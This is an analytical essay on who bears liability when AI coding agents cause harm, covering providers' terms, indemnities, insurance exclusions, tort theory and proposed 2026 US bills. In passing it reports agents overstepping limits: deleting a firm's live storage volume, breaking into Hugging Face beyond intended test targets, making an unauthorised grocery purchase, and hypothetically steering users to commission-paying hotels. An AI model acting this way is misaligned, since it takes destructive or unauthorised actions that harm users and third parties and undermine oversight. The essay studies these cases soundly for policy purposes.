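Anyone who uses a commercial coding agent has accepted its maker's terms of service, which usually put most of the risk on the customer. An engineer at the veterinary software firm probably clicked "I agree" long before her colleague asked the agent to clear out old storage. Her agreement affects who pays for the deletion, though less than the wording of the terms suggests.

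### What customers agree to

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Google, Cursor and Replit. Two researchers separately read the versions available in February 2026. They sorted the clauses by topic: ownership, responsibility and liability, the use of customers' data, and automated or delegated use. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

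AI providers' terms repeatedly give the customer whatever rights the provider has in the output, and make the customer responsible for checking that output and for what happens when they use it. This is a reasonable exchange when the output is a program the customer can sell. But nobody gains anything by owning a command that deletes a live storage volume, so the customer takes on the responsibility and gets nothing useful in return.

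Treude reports that all nine providers shift responsibility this way. The evidence for Amazon is thin, because the only Amazon document he studied was a 2023 service level agreement, and he quotes nothing from it in his findings.

The providers differ more over indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses or legal costs. Replit's users must cover any loss Replit suffers because of their use of the platform, while OpenAI promises to protect its business customers against some claims. Part of the contrast arises because Treude looked at Anthropic's consumer terms but not its business terms, which contain a promise much like OpenAI's. The table below summarises Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for American users, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Cursor's *Terms of Service*.

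| Terms | The most the company will pay the customer | Who indemnifies whom |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, American consumers | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The user covers Anthropic for claims arising from the user's use |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees, with nothing for lost data or profits, except under its indemnity | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims about its inputs or forbidden uses |
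| OpenAI, services for individuals | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Users that are businesses cover OpenAI; private individuals do not |
| Cursor | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The user covers Cursor for misuse, breaches of the terms or the law, and inputs that violate others' rights |

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity for business customers covers only claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. Customers lose it if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features, which seems to give the veterinary firm a reason to keep its approval prompts on. But if the agent deletes the clinics' records, the firm gets nothing from the indemnity, even if it left every safeguard on.

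### Old terms, new agents

Treude mainly argues that these contracts treat delegating work to an agent as ordinary tool use. It is fair to hold a programmer responsible for a suggested line of code they read and pasted into a program. But the contracts apply the same rule when an agent runs fifty commands while the programmer is away. Treude would rather attach responsibility to separate steps, such as starting a task, approving a plan, making a change and deploying it.

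The companies' terms do address agents, however. Anthropic's consumer terms cover "Actions", such as manipulating software, and make the user responsible for all of them. OpenAI's service terms, updated in November 2026 after Treude's study, now include a section on agents. It makes users responsible for what agents do on their behalf, for setting appropriate limits and for reviewing the agents' actions. A Cursor customer who turns on automatic execution accepts "all risks", expressly including data loss. These clauses describe delegation accurately, but the customer keeps the same responsibility with less chance to check actions before they happen.

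Cursor's clause would have applied only if PocketOS had turned on automatic execution and had not negotiated a separate agreement with Cursor.

### Limits on what the terms can do

A contract binds only the parties to it. The veterinary firm can agree to cover its vendor's losses, but it cannot sign away the dog owner's right to sue the vendor.

The law also limits what companies can impose on their own customers, especially consumers. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at €100 or six months' fees in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and at £100 or six months' fees in Britain. Unlike the American version, both versions leave Anthropic's liability unlimited for death or injury caused by its negligence, and for anything else the law does not let it exclude. Neither requires the user to indemnify Anthropic. The product is the same, so the law is the most likely reason for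 the difference.

Even the £100 cap might not be enforceable. In the EU and the UK, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it is unfair, which broadly means it heavily favours the business over the consumer, contrary to good faith. Where the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

Businesses get some protection, but less. In the 1990s St Albans council in England sued the computer company ICL for about £1.3 million, after faulty software overstated the local population and the council set a tax too low. ICL's contract limited its liability to £100,000, but the courts refused to enforce the limit, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance and was better able to bear the loss. A British firm might not be able to rely on that case against Anthropic, because Anthropic's commercial terms put contracts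 with British customers under Irish law.

California law governs Anthropic's contracts with American businesses. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that a contract cannot cap the damages a company owes for harm it causes wilfully. If two businesses agree to cap liability for ordinary carelessness, courts will usually enforce the cap.

### A $500,000 claim

Suppose one of the clinics treats horses. A racehorse worth $500,000 dies because the booking for its operation was among those lost. Its owner has no contract with the veterinary software firm or with the vendor that sold the firm its agent. A court finds that both were careless, puts 60 per cent of the fault on the firm and 40 per cent on the vendor, and lets the owner collect the full amount from either. The firm had paid the vendor $6,000 in the past year.

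If the owner collects from the firm, the firm pays $500,000. If the firm and the vendor had agreed nothing about liability, the firm could then recover the vendor's 40 per cent share, or $200,000. Under terms like Anthropic's commercial ones, the firm can't use the indemnity, because the claim doesn't involve intellectual property. The vendor may also argue that the payment to the owner was an indirect loss, which the terms exclude. Even if the firm wins that argument, the terms cap its recovery at $6,000.

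The owner might prefer to collect from the vendor, which probably has more money. The vendor can't use the cap against her, so it pays her $500,000 and seeks reimbursement from the firm. If the firm had promised to cover all claims arising from its use of the agent, as OpenAI's *Terms of Use* require businesses to do, it might owe the vendor the full amount.

If no indemnity applied, a vendor with terms like Anthropic's commercial terms might recover only $6,000 from the firm and bear the other $494,000 itself, because the cap in those terms protects both sides. Anthropic would probably try to avoid this by arguing that the claim related to the customer's inputs, since the customer must indemnify it against such claims.

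| Who pays the owner first | What the contract provides | Firm's final cost | Vendor's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Nothing about liability | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Firm | Each side's liability capped at $6,000 | $494,000 | $6,000 |
| Vendor | Each side's liability capped at $6,000, and no indemnity applies | $6,000 | $494,000 |
| Vendor | Firm indemnifies vendor | $500,000 | $0 |
| Vendor, and the firm is bankrupt | Firm indemnifies vendor | $0 | $500,000 |

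The court's finding on fault is the same in every row, but it determines the final costs only in the first. A vendor shouldn't rely too heavily on its customers' promises to indemnify it, because a small software firm can sign an indemnity for more than it can pay, as the last row shows.

### Who insures the loss

Whether the firm could pay probably depends on its insurance. American businesses usually buy general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage they cause to others. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), thinks traditional policies may cover AI losses because they don't exclude them. The law firm Fenwick compares this to "silent cyber", the accidental cover for computer attacks that insurers later excluded and replaced with separate cyber policies.

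In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies on products and completed work.

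PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the wording, which defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", including code. A model that outputs a call to `delete_volume` almost certainly fits that definition. The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI and don't specify whose AI. A clinic's own insurer might therefore refuse to pay for the racehorse even though only the clinic's supplier used an agent.

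The exclusions would make no difference to the lost records, because the standard American general liability policy already excludes electronic data from its definition of property. The firm would more likely claim for the clinics' losses under an errors and omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes. But the insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for some of those policies too. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes it as applying to the use of AI "by any person or entity". A firm with both kinds of exclusion could have no cover for the horse or the records.

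It is not yet clear how many firms are in that position. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin had seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use them and expected rapid adoption, though she thought some might prefer to cover AI for a higher premium. A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but his company sells replacement cover.

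Testudo's policy is for businesses that use other companies' generative AI. According to Independent Agent, it covers outsiders' financial losses as well as injury, property damage, defamation, infringement and leaks of protected information. Munich Re and Armilla have also introduced cover for generative AI. The veterinary firm could probably buy Testudo's policy, but the agent's vendor could not. Testudo does not insure developers or anyone who customises a model to create a particular system, because it expects them to rely on traditional technology policies.

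A buyer should check that such a policy covers actions. Testudo's cover for injury and property damage applies to harm from "reliance on, or interaction with," AI outputs. Like the terms of service, this wording fits a person who follows bad advice better than it fits an agent. Nobody read the call to `delete_volume` before the framework ran it, so an insurer could dispute whether the firm had "interacted" with it.

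### Does "I agree" transfer blame?

The firm may have agreed to pay for the vendor's mistakes, but it is less obvious that it also took on the vendor's blame, though there is a reasonable argument that it did. The firm wanted the agent and could have done the work by hand. The terms warned that the agent's actions might contain errors. The vendor charged $6,000 a year, which would make little sense if it also had to insure every customer against a $500,000 loss. A firm that takes the lower price and then complains about the risk seems to want the discount without the condition attached to it.

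This argument is strongest when the customer agrees to something specific. Cursor promises to label automatic execution clearly, and the customer has to enable it. A customer who enables it should know that commands will run before anyone checks them, and has little reason to resent it when that happens.

The argument against letting contracts transfer responsibility is that most people who accept terms of service don't know what they are accepting. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join an invented social network, and almost all missed a clause under which they would give up their first-born child as payment. Treude observes that developers may see the terms only when they create an account, and that products rarely remind them of the duties they have accepted. Reading more carefully might not help much, since every competing tool he studied came with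 similar terms. Customers also can't judge the risk well, because they know far less than the vendor about how often its agent fails.

Even fully informed consent would not determine who is to blame, because blame depends on what people did, which a signature can't change. Suppose a landlord knows that a boiler leaks gas, and the tenant signs a lease that makes all gas leaks the tenant's responsibility. If the leak injures a visitor, the landlord is still to blame. But suppose the landlord had explained the fault, and the tenant, a heating engineer, had agreed to repair it for a month's free rent and then forgotten. Much of the blame would be the tenant's, because the agreement gave the job to someone who understood it and could do it. Kiener's view of taking responsibility fits both cases, since the first tenant may have agreed to answer for the leak but has done nothing to deserve the landlord's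 blame.

By this test, the vendor's terms transfer only some duties. The firm could easily have issued a narrower token, so it is to blame for issuing a broad one, whatever terms it signed. Reviewing everything an agent does is much harder. Anthropic's consumer terms tell users not to rely on actions without independently confirming their accuracy, but accepting that term can't put all the blame on customers when Anthropic's own test showed that people approve most of the dangerous commands. And if a vendor's tests had shown that its model often deletes volumes based on their names, the vendor would be to blame for withholding those results even if the firm had agreed to bear the loss.

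## Which changes to the law would place responsibility better?

In the racehorse example, the veterinary software firm could pay anywhere from nothing to $500,000, depending mostly on the contract and on who had money rather than on who could have prevented the death. Legislators could change that. They usually aim to deter harm by making whoever could prevent it cheaply lose money for failing to. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the standard reasoning that a company liable for harm will look for risks before it releases a system.

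### Charging whoever can prevent the loss

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to charge the loss to the party that can avoid it most cheaply, and let that party decide whether prevention is worth the money. With AI agents, though, several parties can often help prevent the loss.

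Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 10. The model developer can spend 3 on training that cuts the chance by 5 percentage points. The deployer can spend 1 on an access token with narrower permissions, which cuts it by 3 points. Each precaution saves more than it costs. If both act, they spend 4 and the expected loss falls to 2, for a total cost of 6.

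The deployer can avoid harm more cheaply, at about 0.33 per point compared with 0.6 for the developer. But if the law charges only the deployer, the developer has no reason to act and the total is 8. Charging only the developer also gives 8, and so does an equal split. Under an equal split, the deployer still acts because its half of the saving is 1.5, but the developer doesn't because it would have to spend 3 to save 2.5.

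| Rule | Who takes precautions | Spending | Expected loss left | Total | Who bears the loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | Nobody | 0 | 10 | 10 | Victim |
| Only the developer is liable | Developer | 3 | 5 | 8 | Developer |
| Only the deployer is liable | Deployer | 1 | 7 | 8 | Deployer |
| Each pays half | Deployer | 1 | 7 | 8 | Both |
| Each is liable if careless | Both | 4 | 2 | 6 | Victim |
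| The developer is liable, unless the deployer was careless | Both | 4 | 2 | 6 | Developer |

A negligence rule for both parties brings the total down to 6, because each can escape liability by taking a precaution that costs less than it saves. But the victim bears the remaining loss of 2, since nobody was careless. The rule in the last row gives the same total and compensates the victim. Under that rule, the deployer buys the narrow token to avoid being sued, and the developer pays for the training because it expects to pay for any remaining harm.

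Contracts can sometimes correct a bad liability rule. If only the developer is liable, it could offer a discount of 2 to customers who use the narrow token. The deployer and the developer would each gain 1, and the total would fall to 6. That works only if the developer can check the token. Contracts can also weaken a good rule, because a developer that makes its customers reimburse every claim has little reason to spend 3 on training, even when the law holds it liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, complains that the leading developers push liability onto small firms that can hardly test or fix the model.

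The example assumes that each precaution reduces the risk further, which isn't always true. In the clinics' case, the narrow token alone would have been enough to prevent the harm, so holding only the deployer liable would have been nearly right.

### Should careful firms pay?

Steven Shavell compared the two main rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If courts know what care is worthwhile, both rules can make an injurer careful, but they differ in how much of a risky activity they encourage. Suppose using the agent is worth 5 more to the developer and deployer together than doing the work by hand. Under negligence, they spend 4 on precautions, so they use the agent and gain 1. But the victim still has an expected loss of 2, which brings the full cost to 6 and leaves everyone together worse off by 1. Under strict liability, the two companies would also have to pay for that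 loss, so they would do the job by hand.

Strict liability has a similar weakness for victims, because a clinic that expects full compensation has less reason to take precautions such as printing out the week's bookings. Shavell therefore found no rule that gives everyone the right incentives about both how careful to be and how much of an activity to do.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence liability partly because companies don't collect all the benefits of what they build. If the agent also shortened waiting times for pet owners, a benefit worth 3 to them, using it would be worthwhile overall, but strict liability would still discourage it. This objection is fair but limited, because most useful products benefit people who don't pay for them, and we don't usually excuse their makers from paying for injuries.

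To decide a negligence case, a court also has to work out whether more training was worth 3, which is very hard to establish from outside the company. Under strict liability, the developer makes that calculation with its own figures. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, also raises the question of whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. In the example, that remaining risk is the 2 that falls on the victim.

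Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but adjust it. He proposes that courts let people claim for financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. If the model does something like a crime, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people may expect, the injured person could go before a jury without further proof of carelessness. The dog owner could then reach a jury without the evidence she can't get, though she could still lose if the jury decided that the developer had been careful.

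The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* considers giving AI agents legal duties that they could breach, so that the deployer would pay for an agent's mistake as it pays for a clerk's. A legislature could get the same result more simply by making the deployer liable whenever a human doing the same job would have been liable.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for an agent's crimes, wants strict liability for harm from advanced AI. He compares developing such systems to activities like blasting, for which American courts already impose strict liability. He would also require insurance and allow punitive damages for some accidents that came close to being much worse.

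These extra damages are meant for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The other $900 billion is no threat to the company, because it would already be bankrupt. That missing part of the expected cost is $900 billion × 1/1,000, or $900 million. If the same dangerous tendency also has a 1 in 10 chance of showing itself in a smaller accident, a court could charge for it then:

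$900 million ÷ 1/10 = $9 billion

The developer now has a reason to prevent a disaster it could never pay for, if the precautions that stop small accidents also stop large ones. The Hugging Face intrusion is an obvious candidate, because the damage seems to have been modest and the behaviour was alarming.

The award would be hard to set because nobody knows whether the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and the second figure would reduce the award from $9 billion to $9 million. American law is also an obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that such awards should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. If a near miss did $5 million of damage, a $9 billion award would be 1,800 times as much.

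Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies on them to find those risks. This concern applies especially to Weil's proposal, because a company that would owe $9 billion for reporting a near miss has a strong reason not to recognise one. The proposal therefore needs compulsory reporting, and probably outside inspectors, to work as intended. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact is not enough and wants government or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

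The Future of Life Institute has drafted a narrower model bill that would let people injured in a catastrophe recover damages without proving negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. One of its thresholds is at least 100 deaths. This addresses critics' fear of a lawsuit over every small mistake, but it excludes nearly every loss described so far, including the racehorse.

### Bills that would make developers pay

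Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she described it as a discussion draft, so it had not yet been formally introduced. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

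The best argument for the draft is that it helps the dog owner, who didn't choose the agent, couldn't inspect it, and has no contract with anyone who could. Making the developer pay gives her one defendant with money, and she doesn't have to argue about how much training was enough. The main objection is that the developer did not issue the account-wide token. If the final law gave developers no way to recover damages from careless deployers, the result would resemble the second row of the table, in which the deployer doesn't take a precaution that costs 1.

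The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue over AI systems for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Only the defect claim would carry strict liability. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill as S. 2937 on 29 September 2025. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and it has not become law.

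The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* defines "harm" to include financial injury, which ordinary negligence law seldom covers. It defines a product's "design" to include any unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in it, so a developer could not easily argue that a dangerous tendency was never part of the design. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of a specific fault. Terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, which would address the $6,000 cap on the veterinary firm's claim but perhaps still allow a sensible agreement about tokens. The law would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm.

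The bill's treatment of deployers is less convincing. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. The engineer who issued a broad token did neither. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must release such a deployer from the federal case. The dog owner could still sue the veterinary firm for negligence under state law, because the bill displaces only state laws that conflict with it. The developer and the deployer might then be defending separate cases over the same deletion.

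The drafting also needs work. The main section's heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the list of who may sue includes only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals. A business such as PocketOS might therefore have had to ask a state attorney general to sue for it. The requirement to prove a reasonable alternative design refers to the claim for careless design, so it is unclear whether someone suing in strict liability must prove one too.

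The bill's sponsors argue, in a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, that it gives companies a reason to build safe products without prescribing how. This is an advantage when good practice changes every few months, but it also means that a small company would learn little from the bill in advance about what it has to do.

### Hacking that nobody intended

People want more than compensation after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. Some offences under the Act require only recklessness about the damage, but prosecutors must still show that the access was intentional.

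Intent is hard to show when an agent chose the target. Criminal law holds people responsible when they use others as instruments, so a thief who sends a small child to take a purse is guilty of theft. But the thief intended the child to take that purse, while OpenAI's staff meant the agents to break into test software, not into Hugging Face. Courts also treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. This rule could apply to a manager who refused to read the alerts, but not to a company whose staff saw the alerts and failed to pass them on.

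Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators on 30 September 2026 that having to prove intent could limit the use of hacking law in such cases (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The next day, Hawley, who chaired the hearing, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as "announced", while *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced.

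According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a US Senate bill would amend the country's hacking law. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

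The case for criminal liability is strong where the victim doesn't sue. Hugging Face hasn't sued, but a prosecutor would need less cooperation from it than a civil suit would. Criminal penalties can also deter people whom damages don't deter. Murphy has said that executives could face prison, which they couldn't avoid through insurance or bankruptcy.

But "should have known" describes carelessness. Hawley had spoken at the hearing about products made "in a reckless kind of way", and criminal law usually requires at least recklessness for a prison sentence. Nearly every good coding model can now find and exploit software flaws, so most developers would automatically meet the knowledge condition. Their guilt would then depend on whether a jury thought their safeguards were "reasonable". It would be better to keep the "should have known" standard for civil claims and require recklessness for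 crimes.

The bill would not help the clinics, because the agent that deleted their records used a valid token on the firm's own account, which is probably not hacking.

### Loyal agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026 to address agents that harm their own users. The bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It covers consumer agents that shop, book travel or manage accounts on large online platforms. The platforms would have to give registered agents access, and the agents would owe their users duties like those a lawyer owes a client.

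*AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), written by Senator Mark Warner's office for the June draft, lists duties for AI agents and the companies that provide them. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records. The company that provides the agent must take reasonable measures to make sure the agent complies, and nobody can waive the agent's duties by contract.

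This addresses a danger that negligence law handles badly. Suppose an assistant books a hotel that pays its maker a commission, when a similar one nearby costs $40 less. No single customer would sue over $40, but the Federal Trade Commission could, and the June draft would count each affected user as a separate violation. The Office of Senator Mark Warner points out that such an agent may have access to the user's email and credit cards, so the comparison with a trusted adviser is natural.

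An agent's loyalty to its user can harm other people, as when the agent improperly moved Andrew up the queue for gym classes. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when it does something the user never authorised. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Warner's June draft left some of this to the Federal Trade Commission, which was to develop proposals about harm to businesses and government from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes.

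If these proposals had been law when the harm happened, they would probably have worked out as follows:

| Proposal | The dog owner's lost wages | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Covered without proof of carelessness, if the final text includes financial loss | Covered without proof of carelessness |
| AI LEAD Act | Covered, if a defect or careless design caused the deletion | Doubtful, because OpenAI had not sold the prototype and Hugging Face is a company |
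| AI Agent Accountability Act | Not covered, because nobody hacked anything | Covered, if OpenAI lacked reasonable safeguards |
| AI AGENT Act | Not covered, because she was not the agent's user | Not covered, because no consumer was using the agents |

### Is existing law enough?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law will do this better than new rules. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar conclusion about English private law.

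There is a good case for waiting to legislate. Judges have applied old rules to railways, cars and software without a new code each time. At the Senate hearing, Ohm praised the common law for being "flexible and adaptable". A statute written in 2026 might define agents in a way that makes little sense by 2028. It could also lock in a mistake, such as the AI LEAD Act's treatment of careless deployers, that courts would have corrected case by case.

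But courts can develop the law only if cases reach a judgment. *Garcia* settled, and the verdict against Tesla came more than six years after the crash in Key Largo. Tesla has appealed. In the meantime, companies are deciding how much to spend on safety without knowing what they might owe in damages. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks it is still legally unsettled whether developers must guard against harm their models help to cause, and how far users are responsible too (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Ohm praises the common law, but even he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

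The federal government's position is also less consistent than Bessent's sentence suggests. Under the federal framework described in The Fulcrum, developers should not be held responsible for third parties' misuse, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. On 9 October, however, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to report incidents and repair the harm. It did not say what would happen if they didn't, so the threat is difficult to budget for.

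Some legislators want a general duty of care instead. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would impose one on both developers and deployers (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Another draft would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A duty on both parties is the rule that brought the total down to 6. Overriding state law could undo some of that gain if it also removed protections such as California's AB 316.

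In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, a court could often have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

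The new Product Liability Directive already contains disclosure orders and presumptions, which is the best defence of the withdrawal. But it doesn't cover discrimination, and it is aimed at manufacturers, not deployers. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool could have used the withdrawn proposal to get the employer's records. The clinics would have gained less, because a coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system. They could not have demanded disclosure under the proposal, and the presumption would have helped them only if a court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

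### Innovation and open models

At the Senate hearing, Republicans including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Liability does raise costs and will delay or prevent some useful products, but someone has to pay for an accident even if the developer doesn't. Without liability, the clinics and the dog owner pay, which subsidises the agent. A legislator who thinks AI deserves a subsidy could fund it from taxes, which would at least spread the cost beyond the people who happened to be hurt.

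Competition from abroad is a stronger objection to a liability law when foreign companies can ignore it. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint a representative in the United States whom people can sue. If an injured person couldn't get the developer into court, the deployer would owe whatever the developer would have owed. An American business choosing a cheap foreign model would then have to consider whether it might end up paying for harm the model caused.

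Responsibility is harder to place for open models, because once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware, remove its safeguards and use it in ways the developer will never see. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, doubts this. Both sides have something to gain, since Anthropic sells access to closed models.

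In the worked example, the developer of an open model can still spend 3 on training before release, but it can't offer a discount for a narrow token or cut off a careless customer. Strict liability for everything anyone later does with the model would therefore charge the developer for much harm it could not prevent, and might end free releases. Complete immunity would remove its reason to do the training.

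The AI LEAD Act excuses developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Everyone who publishes a model's weights can anticipate that somebody will remove its safeguards, so the exemption may not protect developers of open models when they most need it. A better rule would hold developers responsible for dangers they could have reduced before release, and hold whoever removed the safeguards responsible for the rest.

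### Firms too poor to pay

Liability gives a firm too little reason to prevent losses larger than it can pay. In the worked example, suppose only the deployer is strictly liable and it has assets of 20. A loss of 100 would cost it only 20, so it won't spend 1 to cut the chance of that loss by 3 percentage points, which would save it only 0.6 on average.

Negligence works better on poor firms, because a careful firm escapes the whole bill instead of merely making it less likely. If the developer has taken its own precaution, a careless deployer faces a 5 per cent chance of losing everything it has. Avoiding that is worth 1 to any firm with assets above 20. These are the assets at which each precaution starts to pay for itself:

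| | Strict liability | Negligence, if the other party is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | About 33 | 20 |
| Developer | 60 | About 43 |

Many companies that deploy agents are small and may be unable to pay large damages, which is a serious point in favour of keeping negligence for deployers. Model developers would face this problem mainly in a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance, which most countries require of drivers, would deal with both cases, since the insurer would pay the damages and would charge careless firms more. It depends on insurers being willing to sell the policies, and many are now considering how to exclude AI.

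*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers two ways to rely less on lawsuits. One is to give companies immunity if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems. This would answer Ramakrishnan's concern that liability makes companies secretive. But if the conditions are too easy to meet, the developer keeps its 3 and the total goes back to 8. The U.S. Senate's RISE Act offers this kind of immunity for errors that arise when professionals use AI at work. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* finds that some states are considering similar protection for companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

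Haykel's other alternative is a fund that compensates people regardless of fault. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax of 75 cents on most doses. For agents, a levy could cover the remaining loss of 2 that victims bear under negligence. A fund would especially suit losses too small to justify hiring a lawyer, such as the $31.43 that OpenAI's agent Operator spent on a dozen eggs in February 2025 for a *Washington Post* reporter who had not authorised the purchase.

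A flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same, so it couldn't replace liability. Regulators could raise it for companies whose agents caused more claims, but they would then have to find out which company's agent, model or token had caused each claim.
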